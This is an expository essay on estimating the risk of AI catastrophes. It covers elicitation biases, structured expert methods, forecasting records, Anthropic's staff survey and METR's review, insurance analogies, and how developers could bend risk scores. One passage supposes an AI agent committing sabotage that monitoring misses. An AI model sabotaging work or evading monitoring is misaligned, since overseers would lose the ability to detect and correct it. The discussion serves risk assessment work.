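The wording of a question that asks for a probability can change the number people start from. If the question is whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, there seem to be two possibilities, yes or no, which suggests starting from 1 in 2. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day next week will be Sunday describes the same event but brings seven candidates to mind, which suggests starting from 1 in 7.

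Partition dependence is the tendency of probability estimates to change with how outcomes are divided into categories. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every listed outcome an equal chance and then adjust too little for what they know, which biases their estimates towards an even spread. Across five studies, they found the effect for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

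*Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) describes how a panel, as a result, gives too little probability to likely categories and too much to the others. An expert who considers a catastrophe very unlikely would overestimate its probability.

The evidence is good, though not uniform. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four studies from a 2003 paper by Fox and Rottenstreich, using 603 American participants. In one of the original studies, people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the applicant's chance of getting the job. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested a choice among several candidates. Ding and Feldman reproduced that effect and most of the others, though all were weaker. They found no consistent support for one of the temperature-style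 questions or for a study in which people chose between bets.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people to estimate what share of a car's failures to start was due to each cause on a list. One group saw six named causes and "all other problems", to which it gave 8%. Another group saw the same list without three of the named causes. The first group had given those three 39%, so the second should have given "all other problems" 47%, but it gave only 14%. An assessor who gives experts a list of pathways to catastrophe and a final line for "other" should therefore expect them to underrate whatever is missing from the list.

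### Whether five levels raised the catastrophe figures

In the 272-expert study, an expert who spread the 100 points evenly over the five severity levels would have put 20% on the worst one. The average for dangerous capabilities was close to that, at 21.5%. The form of the question may plausibly have raised some of the catastrophe figures, but nobody has tested this.

A simple model shows what to expect if the hypothesis is right. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, treat a stated probability as a mixture of the support a person sees for an event and a prior belief that all the listed outcomes are equally likely. For *n* categories, a version of this is:

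stated probability = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × (1/*n*)

Here *w* is the weight on the even spread. With five levels and an invented weight of 25%, an expert's answers for the catastrophic level would be:

| Belief | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% |

Under this model, an expert who thought a catastrophe impossible would still answer 5%. A modest bias could therefore explain by itself why every category of risk in the study kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with mitigations. The bias would also shrink the differences between risks, since a tenfold difference in belief (1% and 10%) would become roughly a twofold difference in the answers.

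Under the same model, partition dependence is a poor reason to dismiss the highest figures. The bias pulls answers towards 20%, so a stated average of 21.5% would be slightly lower than the experts' average belief. An average above 20% also requires that at least some experts believed the probability was above 20%. The bias would inflate the lower figures most. With a weight of 25%, a stated average of 10% would correspond to an average belief of 6.7%. Of the 24 categories, 18 had stated averages of at least 10%.

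The experts rated only risks in their own fields, and knowledge weakens the bias, so the weight may have been well below 25%. But expertise in AI misalignment doesn't give someone experience of how often it causes catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues accept that small changes to the definitions of the severity levels could move individual risks across the 10% line. They also report that their figures agree with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, which does not rule out a bias of this size.

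A split-sample test could decide the question. The organisers would randomly divide a new panel in two and give both halves the same definition of catastrophe. One half would divide 100 points between "catastrophic" and "not catastrophic". The other half would divide them among ten boxes, one for "catastrophic" and nine for lesser harms. If the form makes no difference, the average for "catastrophic" should be about the same in both halves. An even spread would put 50% on "catastrophic" in the first form and 10% in the second, a gap of 40 percentage points. If the even spread had a weight of 25% in the panel's answers, the two averages would differ by 10 points. Dividing the observed gap by 40 points would estimate the weight.

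The comparison would need a large panel and would have to use first-round answers, before feedback mixed the two groups' views. The confidence interval for dangerous capabilities implies a standard error of about 2.4 points for the whole sample. If a sample of that size were split in half, the difference between the halves would have a standard error of about 5 points, so a 10-point gap would be barely distinguishable from chance. Combining several risks would help, but less than it might seem, because the same people would be rating each one.

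If the test did find an effect, no number of boxes would be neutral, but organisers could ask the question in more than one form and publish each set of results. The order of the 24 risks would also be more reliable than the percentages, because every risk had the same five levels. If the bias was similarly strong for all the risks, it would have narrowed the gaps between them without changing their order.

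### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

An internal Anthropic survey shows several of these problems in an important judgement. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 was close to automating AI research. The company's automated tests could no longer rule this out. The model had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the company's 0.6 limit for ruling out equivalence to an entry-level researcher.

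Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, chosen to include people in general research and infrastructure roles. The main question was whether better tooling was more than 50% likely to turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met this threshold. Staff said it could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. The company rated the risk from automated research "very low".

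METR, which saw the questions, published its review in May. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is a higher tier in Anthropic's safety framework, and staff read in the first line that the survey was one of the main inputs to deciding whether the model had reached it. The main question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this label might anchor staff towards understating what the model could do. No number is involved, so the effect would be closer to that of a leading question than to that of the wheel of fortune, but any effect would clearly be towards understatement.

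The answer options were a more serious fault. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covers estimates as different as 49% and 0.1%. Even a unanimous vote for that option can support only the claim that the model probably does not meet the threshold, not the claim that the risk is very low. Anthropic does have a partial defence, because replacing one junior researcher is much easier than automating a whole research programme. A 30% chance of the first might mean a far smaller chance of the second, though the survey had no question about that.

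The answers also became unanimous only after follow-up. Five of the 16 respondents had first chosen a higher option. Anthropic messaged them directly and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Correcting misreadings is sensible, but Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk, so it would have missed misreadings in the other direction. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

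One of the five never directly answered the question. METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing reply as a no. In fact, after follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the error, and dropped the point from an updated version of its review. The system card for Opus 4.6 had already disclosed the five initial answers, but the risk report's summary reported only "none".

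METR graded each criticism. "Significant" meant that an issue created real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion:

| Criticism of the survey | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| Lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may judge AI's effect on their work poorly | Significant |
| Missing reply counted as a negative one | Significant |
| Title, opening line and table label could lead respondents | Minor |
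| Follow-up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| Only 16 respondents | Minor |

The second criticism rests partly on METR's own research. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, but the tools had increased it by 19%. A better-worded survey would not fix this kind of error.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model, and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had largely automated any dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the original risk report alone. So Anthropic seems to have reached the right answer, but its survey provided little evidence for it.

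METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting staff enter any percentage. Given what Fox and Clemen found, letting staff enter any percentage is better, because an added option for very low probabilities would let people express them but might also lead some people to choose it.

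## Whether structured estimates are accurate for new hazards

Wording questions neutrally does not give experts knowledge they lack. Supporters of structured methods cite tests in which experts gave good estimates of quantities that later became known. Sceptics reply that those tests covered subjects such as volcanoes, starfish and air traffic, and are weak evidence that experts can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

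### How Delphi has performed

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed studies that compared Delphi with other ways of combining opinions:

| Alternative to Delphi | Delphi did better | Delphi did worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging separate estimates, with no feedback | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 studies | 1 | 2 |

If Delphi were no better than averaging, it would win at least 12 of 14 decided comparisons less than 1% of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats ordinary discussion is weaker, because at least five wins out of six would happen by luck about 11% of the time. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. Counts of wins also don't measure the size of the gains.

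According to *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which introduced the review, validation studies are few and often omit the conditions under which the panel worked. This makes it hard to know which parts of Delphi improve accuracy, or when.

### Performance weights against equal weights

Cooke's classical model has a longer record, because every study that uses it includes seed questions. The true values of the quantities a study is meant to estimate rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used the seed questions from 33 studies. They set the experts' weights with about 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the combined estimates on the rest. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which there are 45 for a study with ten seed questions.

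Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Their score, which is calibration multiplied by information, was typically 1.44 times the score for equal weights. The ratio was about 7.5 in a study of flight crew errors but 0.44 in one on the effectiveness of surgery. When Colson and Cooke scored the weights on the same questions used to set them, the typical ratio was 3.36, so much of the apparent advantage disappeared when the weights were tested on different questions.

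*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42 of them, typically by a factor of 1.63. The gain came from narrower ranges rather than better calibration. The average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. A developer that mainly fears underestimating a risk might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

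Performance weights improved single best estimates less. They cut the typical error by only about 12% compared with an equal-weighted combination of the experts' distributions. Averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted method, but most of that difference came from combining whole distributions rather than averaging medians, which doesn't require seed questions.

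Testing experts can be worthwhile even if the analyst then weights them equally, because many are badly calibrated. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), only 133 of 516 experts passed a standard statistical test of calibration, but most studies had at least one expert who passed.

Other researchers have found smaller benefits or none. The decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the question he had removed. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the sample to 40.

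Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrates this with coin tosses. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. After five heads and five tails they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%, which the analyst then tests on the removed tail. Removing a head lowers the forecast for heads in the same way, so the test always makes the weights look worse than they are.

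Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, doubted that anyone could build a reliable measure of expertise on which to base the weights. Cooke replied, under the same title, that they had ignored the public data on how experts perform. He and his colleagues later tested whether differences between experts are just noise by randomly swapping answers among the members of each panel. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, when only two or three would be expected if the differences were noise.

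So some experts really are better than others at a given set of questions. Bolger and Rowe's objection still applies when the target question is very different from the seed questions, because shuffling answers to seed questions cannot show whether those questions measure the right skill. Much of the evidence for the method comes from its inventor and his collaborators, although they have published the data for others to check.

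### Tests of IDEA

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a destructive starfish. The participants worked in eight groups and made estimates before and after discussion, with 58 people completing both rounds. After discussion, six groups became more accurate and two became slightly less accurate. The groups' 80% ranges, which should contain the true value 80% of the time, typically contained it 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards.

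Years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict accuracy, and peers had not recommended the best performers. A developer that picks its panel by reputation may therefore miss good forecasters. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) applied Cooke's weights to the reef estimates and found that the weights could help but did not guarantee an improvement.

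The COVID-19 pandemic is a closer parallel to new hazards. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) used IDEA to predict whether early findings about the pandemic would hold up when other scientists repeated the research. On 29 claims with reliable repeat studies, experienced participants were right about 61% of the time and beginners about 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Always predicting that a finding would hold up would have been right about 66% of the time, because 19 of the 29 did.

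The method did better on claims from established research. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, similar groups were right about 84% of 25 claims. Both samples are small, so chance may explain part of the difference. But the difference fits sceptics' expectation that a structured method will be less accurate on a new subject than on a mature one.

### What could test an expert on AI risk

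Hemming, Hanea and colleagues recommend seed questions that draw on the same knowledge as the target question, take the same form and are neither easy to guess nor impossibly hard. They prefer questions about the future to questions about the past. For AI risk, an analyst could ask what a forthcoming model will score on a hacking benchmark, how many hospitals will report ransomware attacks next quarter, or how much an AI model will help novices in a controlled trial.

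Experts could answer all the technical questions well and still misjudge the risk of a catastrophe. Those questions test whether they understand AI models, but a catastrophe also depends on what attackers want, how defenders react and whether institutions keep working under stress.

The percentiles in Cooke's method also leave out the extremes. Suppose two experts both say there is a 5% chance that an AI-enabled attack kills more than 10,000 people. One thinks a hundredfold increase in deaths makes an attack ten times less likely, which gives a 0.5% chance of more than 1 million deaths. The other thinks it makes an attack 10,000 times less likely, which gives a 0.0005% chance. Their 95th percentiles are identical, but their estimates of the chance of more than 1 million deaths differ by a factor of 1,000. Scoring seed questions on the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles would not show which expert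 understands extreme events.

An analyst could test experts directly on rare events, but would need a great many events. Suppose an expert gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, and none occurs. If the expert's estimates were right, the chance of that result would be just under 5%. To detect that a 0.1% estimate is far too high, the analyst would need about 3,000 events.

### The record of AI forecasts

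In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 people, some of them specialists and the others "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They made predictions alone, discussed them in groups and revised them. The institute scored the first 38 of 172 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

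Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

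These four misses are not independent, because a single error about the pace of progress in language models could have caused them all. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general, since they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually captured.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend. This is a problem for estimating the risk of catastrophes that have never happened, because they have no trend to extend.

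In the tournament, the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. Weighting participants by their short-term accuracy would therefore probably have changed the group's estimates very little. This is only moderate evidence against seed questions, since 38 questions may be too few to distinguish between forecasters of similar ability.

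In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute later asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

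Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

An expert who had expected this result in 2031 could now raise the estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to about 1.5%, or decide that the test was easier than it looked and a poorer indicator of the ability to make a weapon. Either could be sensible, but the second would be more convincing if the expert had said beforehand what an early pass would mean. The study cannot confirm the 1.5% estimate, although the mistake about timing does not disprove it.

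The institute later collected forecasts for a randomised trial, run by the organisation Active Site, of whether access to language models improves people's skills in a biology laboratory. Superforecasters predicted the outcome more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). In the 2022 tournament, however, specialists were more accurate on the AI questions. Since neither group has been consistently more accurate, a developer choosing a panel has good reason to include both.

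After seeing the trial's results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, that chance would double, so they did not treat laboratory skill as the only obstacle to an attack. Their estimates moved much closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts, which could reflect the new evidence as well as conformity.

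### The case against a single number

Critics of numerical estimates often have in mind deep uncertainty, in which people do not know the probabilities, cannot agree on them or cannot list the possible outcomes. Andy Stirling, a researcher in science policy, argued in *Keep it complex* (2010) that experts who give policymakers one definitive answer hide how much that answer depends on their assumptions. He recommended that they present several answers and state the conditions under which each holds.

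The risk analyst Terje Aven argues that assessors should describe the strength of the knowledge behind each probability, because equal probabilities can rest on different amounts of evidence. Someone may put the chance of heads at 50% after tossing a coin a thousand times, and the chance of an unfamiliar event at 50% because they know nothing about it. The next piece of evidence should change the second estimate far more than the first.

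M. Granger Morgan, who has spent decades interviewing experts about uncertain quantities, supports expert elicitation but warned in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014) that it cannot replace research. He is also wary of averaging estimates from experts who hold different theories of how something works.

An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute with 22 people who disagreed about AI illustrates Morgan's concern. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The ordinary average of these figures is about 10% and the geometric average is about 1.5%. Neither average represents either group's view, and the choice between them changes the result more than sixfold.

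The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Even strong evidence might leave them disagreeing widely. Suppose both groups agree that an event is ten times as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. If the event happens, the sceptics should raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and the worried group should raise theirs from 20% to about 71%.

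### Why decisions need probabilities anyway

Supporters of numerical estimates reply that a developer that refuses to state a probability still relies on one. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would prevent a catastrophe whose harm the developer values at $1 trillion. If the developer cares about expected losses and declines to buy the safeguard, it is acting as if the annual chance of the catastrophe were below 1 in 100,000.

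*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of faster scientific progress against the danger of engineered pandemics. This comparison requires an estimate of the danger. The paper uses the figures from the 2022 forecasting tournament as the best available, but acknowledges that superforecasters and specialists disagreed substantially.

This reply is correct but limited, because a decision implies only that the probability is above or below some level. The developer that rejects the safeguard might believe the probability is 1 in 200,000 or 1 in a billion. It might also have a reason other than expected loss, such as a rule that limits the worst case. So the reply justifies asking which probabilities would change a decision, which doesn't require anyone to pretend to know the exact probability.

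### Ranges, bounds and the strength of the evidence

A developer can often act on a range of estimates. Suppose its experts put the annual chance of the trillion-dollar catastrophe between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The $10 million safeguard is worth buying anywhere in that range, so the experts need not settle their disagreement. A $5 billion safeguard is worth buying only if the chance exceeds 1 in 200, which lies inside the range, so the developer should either pay for better evidence or decide how cautious to be.

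Data can sometimes set an upper bound on the risk of an event that has never happened. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent and comparable trials, its probability per trial is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A developer that has found no serious sabotage in 300 million sessions with an AI agent could therefore put the rate below about 1 in 100 million. At a billion sessions a year, that rate would still allow up to about ten cases annually. The bound fails if the developer's monitoring misses sabotage or if a new model behaves differently, so it is much more useful for routine failures than for a first catastrophe.

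The strength of the evidence should have its own rating, so that readers can distinguish a well-supported estimate of 1% from a guess of 1%. The UN's climate panel rates its confidence in a finding from the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts, and where possible also gives a likelihood. US intelligence agencies also separate confidence from likelihood, and under their standards analysts should not combine a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

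Aven and his colleague Roger Flage have proposed criteria for such a rating, including the quality of the data, agreement among experts and how well people understand the phenomenon. Applied to two AI hazards, questions of this kind might produce these answers:

| Question | Ransomware attacks on hospitals | Existential catastrophe caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Are there relevant data? | Yes, though records seldom show whether attackers used AI | No past cases |
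| Do experts agree? | More about chances of success than about numbers of attackers or damage | No, estimates differ more than a hundredfold |
| Do people understand how it would happen? | Yes, the steps are well documented | Only through competing theories |
| Can anyone test the estimate? | Some steps, through trials and later attack figures | Not directly |

An assessor might rate the evidence "moderate" for ransomware and "weak" for existential catastrophe. These words need written definitions as much as "low" and "unlikely" do. Anthropic came close to this in February 2026, when it rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low, with substantial uncertainty", but it did not define "substantial".

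A developer could also use a rating of "weak" as an excuse for doing nothing. It can prevent this by deciding in advance to use a larger safety margin when the evidence is weaker. For example, it could compare its risk limit with the middle of the experts' range when the evidence is strong, and with the top of the range when it is weak.

### How insurers price terrorism

Insurers have had to price the risk of rare, deliberate attacks with little data. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies without charging for it separately. The attacks cost them more than $30 billion. Many reinsurers, which insure insurers, then stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress created a federal programme to share future losses.

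Firms that model disasters have also offered estimates of terrorism risk. They could use data on blasts and buildings to calculate the damage from a truck bomb at a given address, but they had much less evidence about how often attacks would occur. AIR Worldwide, one of the leading firms, estimated the frequency using a Delphi panel of counter-terrorism experts. People who assess AI risk have a harder task because they lack good data on both severity and frequency.

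Insurers also cap their policies and restrict how much property they cover around likely targets, which limits their possible losses and makes them less reliant on the frequency estimate. In a simplified example with invented figures, an insurer agrees to pay up to $1 billion after an attack, and its experts put the annual chance of one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The expected loss is then between $1 million and $10 million a year. Keeping $1 billion available costs another 5% a year, or $50 million. The insurer therefore needs a premium of $51 million to $60 million, a range of less than a fifth even though the probability estimates differ tenfold.

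The federal programme limits insurers' losses further. Under the terms in force from 2020, each insurer paid losses up to 20% of its premiums from the previous year, and the government paid 80% of the rest. The programme did not cover losses above $100 billion a year.

A frontier developer cannot cap the deaths from a catastrophe in this way, but it can limit exposure by releasing a dangerous capability to a few vetted users first. This may reduce the risk more reliably than further estimates would clarify its size. It works only while the developer controls access to the model.

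Insurers were reluctant to price the attacks that most resemble the worst AI hazards. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that insurers generally tried to exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks from their policies because they could not reliably estimate the frequency or cost of such attacks.

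## Whether interested parties can bend the score

Better scales, panels and questions make an honest assessor more accurate, but they help less when the assessor gains from a low score. A frontier developer that underestimates a risk can release its model sooner, and other people bear most of the harm if the estimate is wrong, whereas an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money.

### Gaming, motivated reasoning and selective evidence

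Gaming means deliberately choosing inputs, definitions or methods to get a wanted score. Motivated reasoning is sincere, but someone who hopes for a low score accepts reassuring evidence quickly and looks hard for flaws in other evidence. Selective evidence means that the published case omits facts that would have raised the score. This can result from gaming or motivated reasoning, but also from a wish to protect trade secrets.

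Motivated reasoning can persist even when people are paid to be accurate. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the same papers from a lawsuit over a road accident. Each person predicted the judge's award and could earn a bonus for getting close. When people learned which side they were on before reading the papers, those playing the plaintiff predicted about $18,600 more than those playing the defendant. The gap was about $6,900 when they learned it only afterwards. The pairs then tried to settle, and 28% of those who knew their sides before reading failed, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards.

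In a risk assessment, small favourable judgements can add up in the same way. Suppose a neutral team would put the expected harm from the ransomware hazard at $40 million a year, which is "high" on the fictional developer's scale. If a hopeful team sets five of the inputs 20% lower, the result is 0.8⁵ × $40 million, or about $13 million, which is "moderate". This could happen without anyone lying, because each input could still be within the range of reasonable opinion.

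Fines and whistleblowers may deter deliberate gaming, but they do little about people who believe their own biased estimates. The lawsuit experiment suggests having assessors judge the evidence before they know which result their employer wants. This is nearly impossible inside a company, where everyone knows a low score is convenient. But outside experts could estimate individual quantities without being told where the threshold lies.

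### The space shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the shuttle *Challenger*. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, his appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones.

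Feynman later described asking three engineers and their manager to write down, separately, the chance that an engine failure would stop a flight from being completed. Two of the engineers wrote the equivalent of about 1 in 200 and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he gave 1 in 100,000.

The shuttle fleet flew 135 missions and lost two. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been about one in a million.

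Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of success so that funding continued, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The first would be gaming and the second could involve motivated reasoning, but the figure alone is not enough to tell them apart. He also found that standards for approving a launch had gradually loosened. Each time a flight survived damage to the seals in its booster rockets, its survival was used as an argument for accepting the same damage again.

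This is a case history with a handful of estimates, so it cannot show how often incentives distort scores. But it does support asking people at different levels of an organisation for separate written estimates, as in the first round of a Delphi panel. This precaution takes little effort and can reveal a gap that a single official figure hides.

### Banks' models of their own risk

Banking offers stronger evidence. Regulators let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Capital is expensive, so a bank saves money if its models estimate lower risk. Researchers can check these estimates against whether borrowers later default or repay.

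Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied this incentive in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, using records of individual loans in Germany. German banks began using their own models for this purpose in 2007 and moved their loans over one portfolio at a time. A bank therefore had some loans under its own models and others under the older, standard rules at the same time, and a single firm might have borrowed under both.

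In the 2016 version of the study, actual default rates exceeded the models' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Banks with more to gain understated risk more. They also charged higher interest on loans made under the model-based rules, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they reported to the regulator. This makes an innocent modelling error less plausible, though the people who set the interest rates may not have built the models.

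*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compares banks' trading losses with the risk levels they reported. Banks report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. In a quarter of about 63 trading days, a bank that reports accurately should exceed that figure 0.6 times on average. When a bank's equity fell, making extra capital harder to provide, its losses exceeded the reported figure substantially more often in the following quarter. This pattern was stronger at banks with larger trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress, so the reports were least informative when regulators most needed them.

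Later checks did not prevent this, although under the international rules a bank's capital requirement starts to rise the fifth time it exceeds its limit in about 250 trading days. A bank short of capital could still gain immediately from a low estimate and face the higher requirement later, if at all.

Both studies concern frequent losses that outsiders could eventually count. Frontier developers' estimates are much harder to check, so developers have more room to understate risk. Their incentives also differ from those of banks, since a serious accident could destroy a company's reputation and many of its staff took their jobs because they worry about AI. The banking evidence therefore gives good reason to expect pressure towards low scores, but it does not measure how large the bias is at any AI company.

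### Where each method can bend

Every scoring method leaves choices to the person running it. Some of those choices can change the result as much as a real change in the hazard:

| Method | Choice | Effect in an invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | How many attempts the model gets at each task | A model with a 20% chance per independent attempt succeeds 89% of the time if it gets ten |
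| Risk matrix | Which side of a category edge an estimate falls | Calling an 11% chance of a billion deaths 9% cuts the score from 15 to 10 |
| Tested experts | Whether to weight the experts by their test results | The ransomware hazard is "moderate" with the weights and "high" without them |
| Delphi panel | Who joins | Seven sceptics and three worried experts give a median of 0.12%, and the reverse gives 20% |

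The Delphi row uses the two groups' figures from the adversarial collaboration on AI risk and assumes that each expert gives their group's figure. Taking the median limits the effect of one extreme answer, but an organiser can still determine the result by choosing which group has the majority on the panel.

Cooke's method limits this power because it weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, but whoever writes those questions can still influence the weights. In the earlier example, Ann put the chance of a successful attack at 1% and Cara at 2%. If Cara did badly on the seed questions, the panel would use Ann's figure, which gives 0.2 extra attacks a year that get past the safeguards and expected harm of $10 million a year. If Ann did badly instead, the panel would use Cara's figure, which gives 0.5 extra attacks and expected harm of $25 million, the developer's limit. An analyst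 who knows both experts' specialities could guess which questions would favour whom.

Interested parties can bend the score under any method by omitting a scenario. If the limit applies to each scenario separately, they can also split one, so that a $40 million hazard becomes two $20 million hazards that both pass.

Auditors can sometimes detect ratings that have been bent to fall on one side of a fixed boundary. Suppose the boundary between two likelihood levels is 10%, and a company has rated 40 hazards between 9% and 11%. If the true values are spread evenly across that range, about 20 ratings should fall below the boundary, and the chance of 32 or more doing so is about 1 in 11,000. But a developer with only a few catastrophic hazards will never produce enough ratings for this test, and even with a suspicious pattern, auditors could not tell whether the raters were dishonest or hopeful.

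### A threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists updates to two thresholds among the policy changes since February, one for the automation of AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. A developer could revise a threshold as models approach it to avoid the consequences of reaching it. But a careful assessor should also revise a threshold after finding that the old wording measured the wrong thing, so a revision alone is weak evidence either way.

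The research threshold shows how much judgement it can take to apply a numerical trigger. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold under Anthropic's policy. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic need only "observe or expect". For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of it, and it must seem likely that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration.

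A good argument for this wording is that a threshold based only on observation would trigger too late. Anthropic says in a securities filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", and by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. The policy also distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, since more productive researchers may still have to wait for computing power. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk assessment for overlooking substantial acceleration before full automation, which the second route covers.

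But the wording leaves Anthropic to estimate how fast its models would have improved without AI, a baseline that nobody can observe. If an index of capabilities rises by 20 points a year, the acceleration is 2.0 with a baseline of 10 points and 1.8 with a baseline of 11, so a one-point difference in the estimate determines whether the company has met its threshold.

### What Anthropic and METR concluded

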